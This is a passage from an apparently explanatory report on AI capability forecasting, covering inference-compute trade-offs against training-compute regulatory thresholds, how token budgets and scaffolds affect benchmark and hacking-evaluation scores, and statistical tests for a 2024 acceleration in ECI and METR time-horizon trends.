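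The larger model's advantage was generally greatest on the harder benchmarks. Each slope comes from just two points, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but the pattern fits the mathematical model in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), in which more training makes extra attempts more productive, up to a limit. If that is right, $a$ in the formula should rise with $T$ on hard tasks. A forecaster who measured $a$ on older models would then underestimate how much newer models gain from larger inference budgets.

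Results vary just as much between benchmarks. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that small models beat much larger ones on competition mathematics with a hundredth to a thousandth of the total computation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models at equal compute and found that using the compute for a larger model usually worked better than using it for reasoning. The reasoning models wrote answers 7 to 15 times as long. They were nearly as efficient as the ordinary models on open-ended questions but much less efficient on multiple choice. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection.

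The range of 0.7 to 0.9 is a reasonable starting point for verifiable science and mathematics questions of moderate difficulty, but there is no good reason to expect the same range for a month-long software project.

### Rules based on training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need closer attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposed international agreements that would ban training above a limit, which ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations depending on the proposal.

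If inference compute can replace training compute, a model below a threshold can perform like one above it. For a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations, the formula gives the following multiples if it takes 1.16 or 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

| Training compute of the model to match | Tokens needed, compared with that model |
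|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ | 14–25 times as many |
| $10^{26}$ | 210–630 times |
| $10^{27}$ | 3,000–16,000 times |

Ord gives the example of a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that matches a $10^{27}$ FLOP model by using 10,000 times the inference compute. The trade-off in the first row of the table is plausible on many tasks. The second is near the limit of what Villalobos and Atkinson thought combined techniques could achieve, and the third is beyond it except on tasks where answers are easy to check. Those exceptions may include dangerous tasks, and Villalobos and Atkinson name hacking as a possible one. Someone who needs to succeed only once can justify spending far more on inference than would make sense for everyday use.

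Ord and Ruiloba Portilla both conclude that thresholds are still useful. Models above the threshold can use extra inference too, so the most capable models are still likely to be those with the most training compute. But a threshold meant to mark a safe level needs a margin. Suppose regulators consider models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations dangerous at ordinary levels of inference compute, and expect some people to use 100 times as much. By the formula, the threshold should be 1.4 to 1.7 orders of magnitude lower, at roughly 2 to $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations.

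Developers can also use inference compute to improve the next model. They let a model work for a long time on many problems, keep the best solutions, and train a new model to produce answers of that quality more quickly. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in a similar way, and the final network played at a professional level even without search. Ruiloba Portilla thinks this method challenges thresholds more than large inference budgets after release do, because he found that those budgets bring diminishing returns and that their benefit still depends on training compute. His evidence that developers use the method is indirect. They are training smaller models on more data, which reduces the compute needed for long runs, but he couldn't observe whether they were repeatedly training new models on the resulting solutions.

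Adding inference compute to the threshold would be awkward, because the same model could fall above or below it depending on how someone used it. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to use large inference budgets, though he admits that this would make the rule less clear. Regulators could also rely on capability tests run with large inference budgets. The EU AI Act, unlike SB 53, allows officials to classify a model by its capabilities, and its code of practice already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

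Another possibility is to control how models are used. Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference in *Beyond Training* and found that commercial providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself, and anyone able to retrain a model can remove the controls built into it.

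## How much capability do small budgets and weak elicitation hide?

A model can score well below what it could achieve if testers give it too few tokens or an unsuitable scaffold. A much larger token budget adds almost nothing on some current benchmarks but more than ten points on others, and on hacking tasks it can make the measured time horizon several times longer. The shortfall matters most for forecasts when it grows from one generation of models to the next, because the trend line is then too shallow as well as too low.

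### Improvements made after training

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of techniques that improve a finished model: tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several answers, and better data for fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on selected examples). They estimated each technique's compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would have helped as much.

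| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original compute | Inference compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolds | An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
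| Choosing answers | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning a model on its own solutions to coding puzzles, after checking them | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original.

The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published comparisons, usually of a small model with the technique and a larger one without it. Researchers tend to test a new technique where it works best. A huge gain can also mean only that extra training compute barely helps on that benchmark. One estimate, for a model fine-tuned on scientific papers that also used majority voting, was a gain of 1.2 million times, which they considered implausible. They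 also suspected that combining several techniques would give much less than the product of their separate gains.

In 2023, a tester who didn't ask a model to work step by step could miss a gain equivalent to using nine times the training compute. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work step by step without being asked, so testers now get some of these gains by default.

### How much the scaffold matters now

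Published comparisons often suggest that the scaffold still makes a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several ("harness" means scaffold). On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

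Some of the measured difference between scaffolds may be noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once, although ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified have differed by up to 6 points. They tested seven models in three popular coding scaffolds and repeated some runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did running the same scaffold again. They also compared the scaffolds in pairs on 445 other tasks, using four of the models, and in eight of the 12 comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

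There were exceptions. The scaffold OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that the output limit has cut off. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it beat the simplest scaffold by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A scaffold that suits a model badly can therefore hide a good deal of capability, but none of the three was always best.

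METR reached a similar conclusion about its time horizons. Its usual scaffolds are fairly simple and not tuned to any one developer's models, so critics had wondered whether the developers' own products would do much better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compares them by repeatedly resampling the results. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex won in only 14.5%. Developers build these products for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work without a user. GPT-5 in Codex still ended many runs by offering further help.

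The scaffold can matter more outside coding. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests web browsing, though the second estimate is very uncertain. Averaged over many benchmarks, the model still matters far more than the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

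Scaffold choice therefore seems more likely to add scatter around today's coding trends than to change their slope. Token budgets can have a more systematic effect.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this for AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three generations of models from each of two developers (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models attempted tasks from five benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, TerminalBench (command-line jobs), HealthBench (medical conversations with marking schemes written by doctors) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects).

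McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's results on two hacking benchmarks. Ten models attempted the first, a set of 71 short challenges. Five models attempted the second, The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

In the five main benchmarks, all the models used the same simple scaffold, with three aids to longer work:

- They had budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times what many testers allow. (The hacking budgets went up to 100 million.)
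- Once the text in a model's working memory passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and carried on.
- They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. Another model ended the attempt if it judged that three or more submissions in a row were really the same answer.

Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. An attempt succeeded if any of its submissions was right. On HealthBench, the attempt's score was that of its best submission.

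The table shows the gain from the usual budget to the large one, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which uses its own points. The figures after ± are the reported spreads.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Large budget | Average gain | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.9 ± 10.1 |
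| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 ± 7.5 | 15.5 ± 12.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

The spreads in the top two rows are about as large as the gains, so an average of 12 points doesn't reliably predict how much any one model would gain. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because it is based on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half extra problems. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

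The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual budget range. For TerminalBench, that corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median limit on its tasks is 15 minutes. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. Testers can therefore miss a lot of capability on software tasks if they set a tight limit, but little if the limit is generous. On HealthBench, by contrast, over 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

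The hacking results show the most room for improvement. All ten models were still improving on the short challenges at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of the tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the score by roughly the same number of points.

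Forecasters who use published scores often can't correct for these effects because they don't know the token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report scores on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. Epoch AI also raised its usual allowance for FrontierMath from 100,000 tokens to 1 million during 2025, so part of the rise in published scores may come from the larger allowance.

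### Why the shortfall can grow

The most important result for forecasting is that newer models had more tasks within reach than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. For tasks of average difficulty, they estimated that reach grew between the oldest and newest models by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the short hacking challenges, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. On the first three, the gains were largest among the harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently, except on HealthBench.

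Harder tasks usually take more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A small budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. This hides more of a new model's capability than an old model's, because the old model would have failed those tasks anyway.

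To see how the token budget affects a forecast, suppose testers score three generations of models twice, once with a small budget and once with a budget 100 times larger.

| Generation | Score with the small budget | Score with the large budget | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| 3 | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| 5 (projected) | 60 | 86 | 26 |

The scores rise by 10 points per generation with the small budget and by 16 with the large one. A forecaster who sees only the small-budget scores will expect the fifth generation to score 60, although it could score 86 with the large budget.

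To see where the extra slope comes from, let $A_g$ be the score of generation $g$ with the small budget $B_0$, and let $b_g$ be the number of points that it gains from each tenfold increase. With a budget of $B$, the score is

$$S_g(B) = A_g + b_g \log_{10}(B/B_0)$$

and from one generation to the next it rises by

$$\Delta A + \Delta b \,\log_{10}(B/B_0)$$

In the example, $b_g$ is 1, then 4, then 7, so $\Delta b$ is 3. A budget 100 times larger raises the slope by $3 \times 2 = 6$ points, from 10 to 16.

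If every generation gained equally from extra tokens, $\Delta b$ would be zero, and the forecaster could correct the small-budget line by moving it up. When $\Delta b$ is positive, the line is also too shallow, so moving it up isn't enough. A forecaster who learned that the third generation was 14 points better than its score, and added 14 to the projection, would still predict only 74 for the fifth.

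The trend line from small-budget tests may still predict future scores at small budgets well, but it doesn't forecast what people will be able to do when they spend more.

AISI found this effect in its hacking tests. It estimated 80% time horizons for models released over the previous year, using budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. The trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, which a 60% steeper trend would shorten to about 2.9 months. Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to about six hours at the slower rate and 17 at the faster one. This calculation is only illustrative, because the earlier estimate covers a different period.

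For the best models, the larger token budget raised the time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with another AISI result. In its May 2026 update, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. Both models were well above the earlier trend at that budget, so the small-budget test detected the jump.

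The method may explain part of the conflict. AISI calculated the 2-hour figure by counting runs as failures if they hadn't succeeded by 2.5 million tokens. But the agent had 50 million tokens available, and it might have finished sooner if it had been told its limit was 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues also calculated their small-budget scores from long runs, so their gains could be somewhat too large for the same reason.

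It is uncertain how many kinds of task show a growing shortfall. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models clearly gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on the short hacking challenges. The pattern was similar but weaker on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and with only six models it could be due to chance. It was slight or absent on the other three benchmarks they checked.

Greater efficiency also reduces how much capability a small budget hides. On hacking challenges of average difficulty, the newest models needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest, so they could fit more work into the same budget. AISI found that progress was also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

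### How far to trust the large-budget scores

Giving a model right-or-wrong feedback on each answer is realistic when a program can check the work, as with software or formal proofs, but not for a new scientific question or a medical diagnosis. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25 points with it and 9 without it.

Even without feedback, the scoring was generous. If a model gave five different answers and the third was right, it got full credit, even though nothing showed which answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their right answers.

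Giving credit for second and later submissions could account for the whole no-feedback gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The large budget added 8.3 points, and those submissions added 9.3 in total. The models had no tools and could reason for at most 16,000 tokens at a time. A first answer therefore normally fits within the usual 64,000-token budget, so most of the extra tokens must have gone to further answers.

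Extra submissions can't explain the whole gain on FrontierMath. They added only 5.3 points without feedback, while the larger budget added 11.4. At least six points therefore came from attempts where the first answer was right but arrived after the usual million tokens. A test that allowed one answer and a larger budget would have counted those too. Because there were only 12 problems, this is weak evidence, but this kind of gain would also matter in ordinary use.

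A plateau is hard to interpret because either the model or the test may have caused it. On The Last Ones, a simulated cyber attack, two models stopped improving before the budget ran out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* had earlier found no plateau in seven models on The Last Ones or a second simulated attack.

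On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and very few ran out of tokens. The model may have been unable to find a better answer, or a scaffold that pushed it towards new approaches might have kept the score rising. The plateau on HealthBench could reflect missing medical knowledge, an unsuitable scaffold or an unreliable grading model.

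The hacking results may not apply to other fields. When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, the model's time horizon on mostly software tasks barely changed. AISI's March study cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that the pattern seen in hacking holds for all software engineering.

The trend also depends on how testers use the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% and the success rate on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting than older ones, and a few of the newest did worse when the budget was split. A trend based on many short attempts would therefore be shallower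 than one based on single long attempts, even with the same total budget. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues advise anyone tracking progress to test all models under the same rules and across the same wide range of budgets.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, to decide whether a release is safe. Underestimating a model's capabilities is a more serious error here than in most forecasts. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 20%, testing only at 2 million tokens would have led it to wrongly conclude that they weren't needed.

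Some of the objections to generous testing are also weaker for hacking. An attacker needs to succeed only once and can usually tell whether an attack has worked, so it is realistic to give an agent that feedback in a test. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) showed that less than $36 of computing could raise an agent's score on a set of security exercises for students by more than 40% relative to its starting level. The largest gains came in settings where the agent could start again after a failure. Many real systems don't allow that, because they lock the account or raise an alarm.

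A single run with a large budget is affordable. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing costs more in total because it requires many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular proposes choosing budgets by the cost per success, which is the total cost of the runs divided by the number that succeed. For example, a short run that costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time would cost $50 per success, while a long run that costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time would cost about $33. The long run is therefore better value for both attackers and testers. Beyond some budget, the cost per success rises again because the extra tokens are spent on runs that have already gone wrong.

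Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts and turns until the score stops improving, and publishing evidence that it has stopped. AISI is similarly trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete new tasks. It is also working on ways to estimate large-budget results from smaller runs, which testers will need for models that are still improving at the largest budget they can use.

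Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that even a test with a large budget gives only a lower bound on capability, because someone may later find a better tool or scaffold. They suggested a safety buffer, with safeguards applied before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. Anthropic was already doing something similar by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. If newer models gain more from large budgets, the buffer has to grow. In the invented series, the required buffer grows from 2 points for the first generation to 14 for the third.

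## Did the trend break in 2024, and how can a forecaster tell?

Since 2024, the best AI models have improved about twice as fast as before on most measures that go back far enough to compare. Statisticians call a lasting change in a trend's level or slope a structural break. There is good evidence that progress sped up, but it is less clear when the change happened and whether the trend steepened once or is still getting steeper.

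### One line or two

The simplest test fits the data twice, once with a single straight line and once with two lines that meet at a break. The bent line always fits at least as well, because it can copy the straight one by using the same slope on both sides. A better fit therefore proves nothing by itself. One remedy is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for every adjustable number:

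$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

Here $n$ is the number of data points, $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. The fit with the lower score is the better choice.

Epoch AI ran this test on ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025, using only the 17 models that set a new record. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, a level and a slope, and the bent line adds a second slope and a break date. With 17 points, each added number raises the BIC by 2.8, for a total penalty of 5.7. The bent line still had the better (lower) BIC, 47.0 against 50.4, because it cut the squared errors by about 41%. The best break date of the 5,000 tested was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

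A difference of 3.4 is moderate evidence. The data are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one, by Epoch AI's conversion. A forecaster who had given a break a 50% chance should now give it 85%, and one who had given it 20% should now give it 59%.

The break's date and size are less certain than the exact date suggests. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line had the better BIC score in about 80% of the samples. The 90% range for the break date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times. The test is also slightly biased towards finding a break, because searching thousands of dates gives the bent line many chances to fit noise, but BIC penalises the date as just one ordinary parameter.

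### Predicting the next models

Forecasters care more about how well a curve predicts future models than how well it fits past ones. Expanding-window validation tests prediction directly by repeating a backtest. In each round, the tester fits the curve to the older models and measures its errors on the later ones, then adds the next model to the older group before refitting. A curve that fits noise in the early data will usually predict later models badly, so the method needs no separate penalty for complexity.

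Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this method to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark. It compared eight curves on each:

- One was a single straight line.
- Two allowed a break. The first was a line with at most one bend, and the second was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.
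- Five grew steeper smoothly. They ranged from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the cutoff. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models did best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The broad conclusion held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models, only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or a daily series of the best score so far.

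However, the separate lines performed only slightly better than the other options. Epoch AI checked whether leaving out a single model, or a short stretch of days, would change the ranking, and on each measure several of the smoothly steepening curves also performed well. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a single straight line than for two separate lines.

The validation also doesn't remove all hindsight. The researchers fitted each curve without the later scores, but they chose the eight curves in 2026, after reasoning models had proved important. A forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released.

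On WeirdML, progress didn't speed up, and a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If so, it is another case of a tight budget hiding gains that appear elsewhere. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and progress on other kinds of work may not have changed as much.

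### Why the ECI growth rates differ

Epoch AI again fitted non-reasoning and reasoning models separately, using data from 1 September 2026. The new rates were 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, compared with 8 and 15 in the test that found a break in April 2024.

| Method | Models used | Slower rate | Faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bent line | 17 records, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year (90% range 6 to 11) | 15.5 points a year (13 to 18) |
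| Separate lines | 10 non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025, and 13 reasoning records, September 2024 to June 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

The newer rates fall within the older ranges, so the two results don't conflict. The slower rates differ partly because the bent line starts in 2021 and includes the large gains that led up to GPT-4, while the separate non-reasoning line starts with GPT-4.

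The two methods also handle a sudden jump differently. When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for non-reasoning models at about 132.6, so reasoning models began with a jump of 4.7 points. A single bent line can't include a jump because its two parts have to meet, so it can only approximate the jump by bending early. If you extend the two separate lines backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A method that makes the lines meet could therefore find a break in the first half of 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

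A misdated score probably also made the fitted break earlier. The data used to fit the bent line listed Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. In the newer table, the version released that May scores only 127.2, and the version released in late September scores 132.7. So the older data seem to have dated the September version's score to May, just after the fitted break.

### METR's doubling times

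METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow have also become steeper.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original, for 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Post-2023 models, after a correction in March 2026 | 129 days (95% range 104 to 158) | 7 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The 129-day figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and the newest figure comes from Kinniment and colleagues. METR's original report suggested a possible speed-up, with a doubling every three to five months from 2024, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that this guess relied on six data points.

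The last two rows don't show that growth sped up again during 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is inside the range for the earlier estimate, and METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

Changing the tasks can change the trend considerably. On METR's original tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 137 minutes for GPT-5, a doubling every 187 days. On the larger suite introduced in January 2026, it rose from about 4 minutes to 214, a doubling roughly every 153 days. The models and release dates are the same, so the choice of tasks alone made growth look about a fifth faster. METR didn't retest any models from before 2023 on the larger suite, so a trend line from 2019 to the present has to join old measurements to new ones at 2023, shortly before the suspected break.

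Other corrections have had less effect on the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons more than older ones. Fixing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. At 129 days per doubling, horizons double between five and six times in two years, so the correction changes a doubling time measured over that period by about 6%.

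ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis changed doubling times by less than 10%, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A similar percentage rise for every model would move the trend line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, so the horizons of recent models would be too low and true growth would be faster than METR's estimates.

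### A projection from June 2024

The ECI scores show how much the break would have mattered to a forecaster. GPT-4 has a score of 126.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later in June 2024, has 130.0, so the record had been rising by about 3 points a year. Two years later, in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's table.

| Assumed growth | Basis | Projection for June 2026 | Shortfall |
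|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 136 | 26.5 |
| 6 points a year | Non-reasoning line | 142 | 20.5 |
| 8 points a year | Bent line before April 2024 | 146 | 16.5 |

All three projections are far too low. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that five points correspond to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that is right, the shortfalls equal three to five doublings, and the projected horizons would be 10 to 40 times too short.

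Even the later rate of 14 points a year gives only 158, which is 4.5 points too low. That shortfall is about the size of the jump between the two lines, so the forecaster would have needed to predict both the jump and the steeper slope to get the level right.

The starting point matters a lot in a projection this short. GPT-4 was an unlucky choice because its score is about three points above the non-reasoning line that Epoch AI later fitted. The score is also uncertain, with a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1, so growth up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been anywhere from zero to 7 points a year.

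Using a longer history would have improved the forecast, but it would still have been too low. In the older version of the index, which includes models from before 2023, starting the trend at GPT-3.5 in March 2022 gives 5 points a year and a projection of 140. Starting it at DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 gives about 10 points a year and a projection of 150 or 151, which is still about 12 points too low.

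The example uses some hindsight, since the ECI didn't exist in 2024. Its scores also change whenever Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks and refits the index. Between the two versions, GPT-4 rose by 0.4 points, o3-pro fell by 1.2, and Gemini 3 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-5.2 to slightly behind it. Changes of that size can reorder models with similar scores, but they are far smaller than errors of 16 to 26 points.

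A forecaster following the scores as they came out could have noticed the break within about five months. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction range for the next record on the non-reasoning line. In September 2024 the top of that range was just under 138, so o1-preview at 135.8 and o1-mini at 136.6 would not have looked unusual. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, well above the top of the range, which was then about 139. By the end of February 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also scored above the range. Epoch AI calculated the range with data up to February 2025. A forecaster working earlier would have had fewer models and therefore a wider range, and might have taken longer to notice the break.

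Telling a jump from a steeper slope took longer. After a jump, new models' results stay a constant distance above the old trend line, while a steeper slope makes the gap grow. It takes many months of releases to see the difference, so in August 2025 Greenblatt still couldn't rule out a single jump.

### Did progress speed up before reasoning models?

A break in April 2024 would come five months before the first reasoning model. The fitted date is weak evidence for such an early change, because the jump and the misdated Gemini score both shift the estimate earlier. In METR's data, Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, dated to October 2024.

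The individual scores are better evidence. Among models that don't use long reasoning, Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 a year later. This gain of 11 points followed a gain of less than one point the year before. The non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year therefore averages a year of almost no progress with a year of progress nearly as fast as in the reasoning era.

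Time horizons had also started to climb. On METR's original tasks, the record stood at 8.6 minutes in November 2023. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 19 minutes in June 2024, three months before o1-preview reached 22 minutes. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without long reasoning, reached 30 minutes in October. The uncertainty ranges for these models overlap heavily, but the estimates don't suggest that faster growth began only with o1.

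Reasoning models probably account for the jump in late 2024 and for many of the later records, but something had already begun to speed up progress. The label "reasoning" is also imprecise. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 onwards the label depends only on release date. Epoch AI points out that larger inference budgets and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived within the same few months, and curve fitting can't separate their effects.

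### Was 2023 just a slow year?

There are only 17 records, so the slow period before the break depends on a few models. In the extended version of the index, the record rose from 104 with Gopher in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023. That is about 17 points a year, slightly faster than the rate since 2024. After GPT-4, progress almost stopped for a year. On this reading, the fast pace is normal, and 2023 was an interruption while other developers caught up with GPT-4.

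The early scores are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Gopher's 90% range is 82 to 110, and Epoch AI warns against relying on point estimates from before 2023. METR's data go back further and don't support the idea. Between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon on METR's original tasks doubled about every 200 days. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it doubled about every 130 days. The recent pace is therefore also faster than the pace before the slow year, though a slow 2023 makes the contrast look sharper than it would over a longer period.

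### Could an uneven scale create a break?

Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch in the time horizon scale, between about 2 and 30 minutes, that could make steady progress look like a speed-up. The record horizon was in that range from GPT-4's release until late 2024, so a modest improvement in ability could have produced a large rise in the horizon.

Growth sped up after models passed 30 minutes, when it should have slowed if this were the whole explanation. On METR's original tasks, the horizon took 644 days to rise about sevenfold, from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1. It then took 342 days to rise about sevenfold again, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

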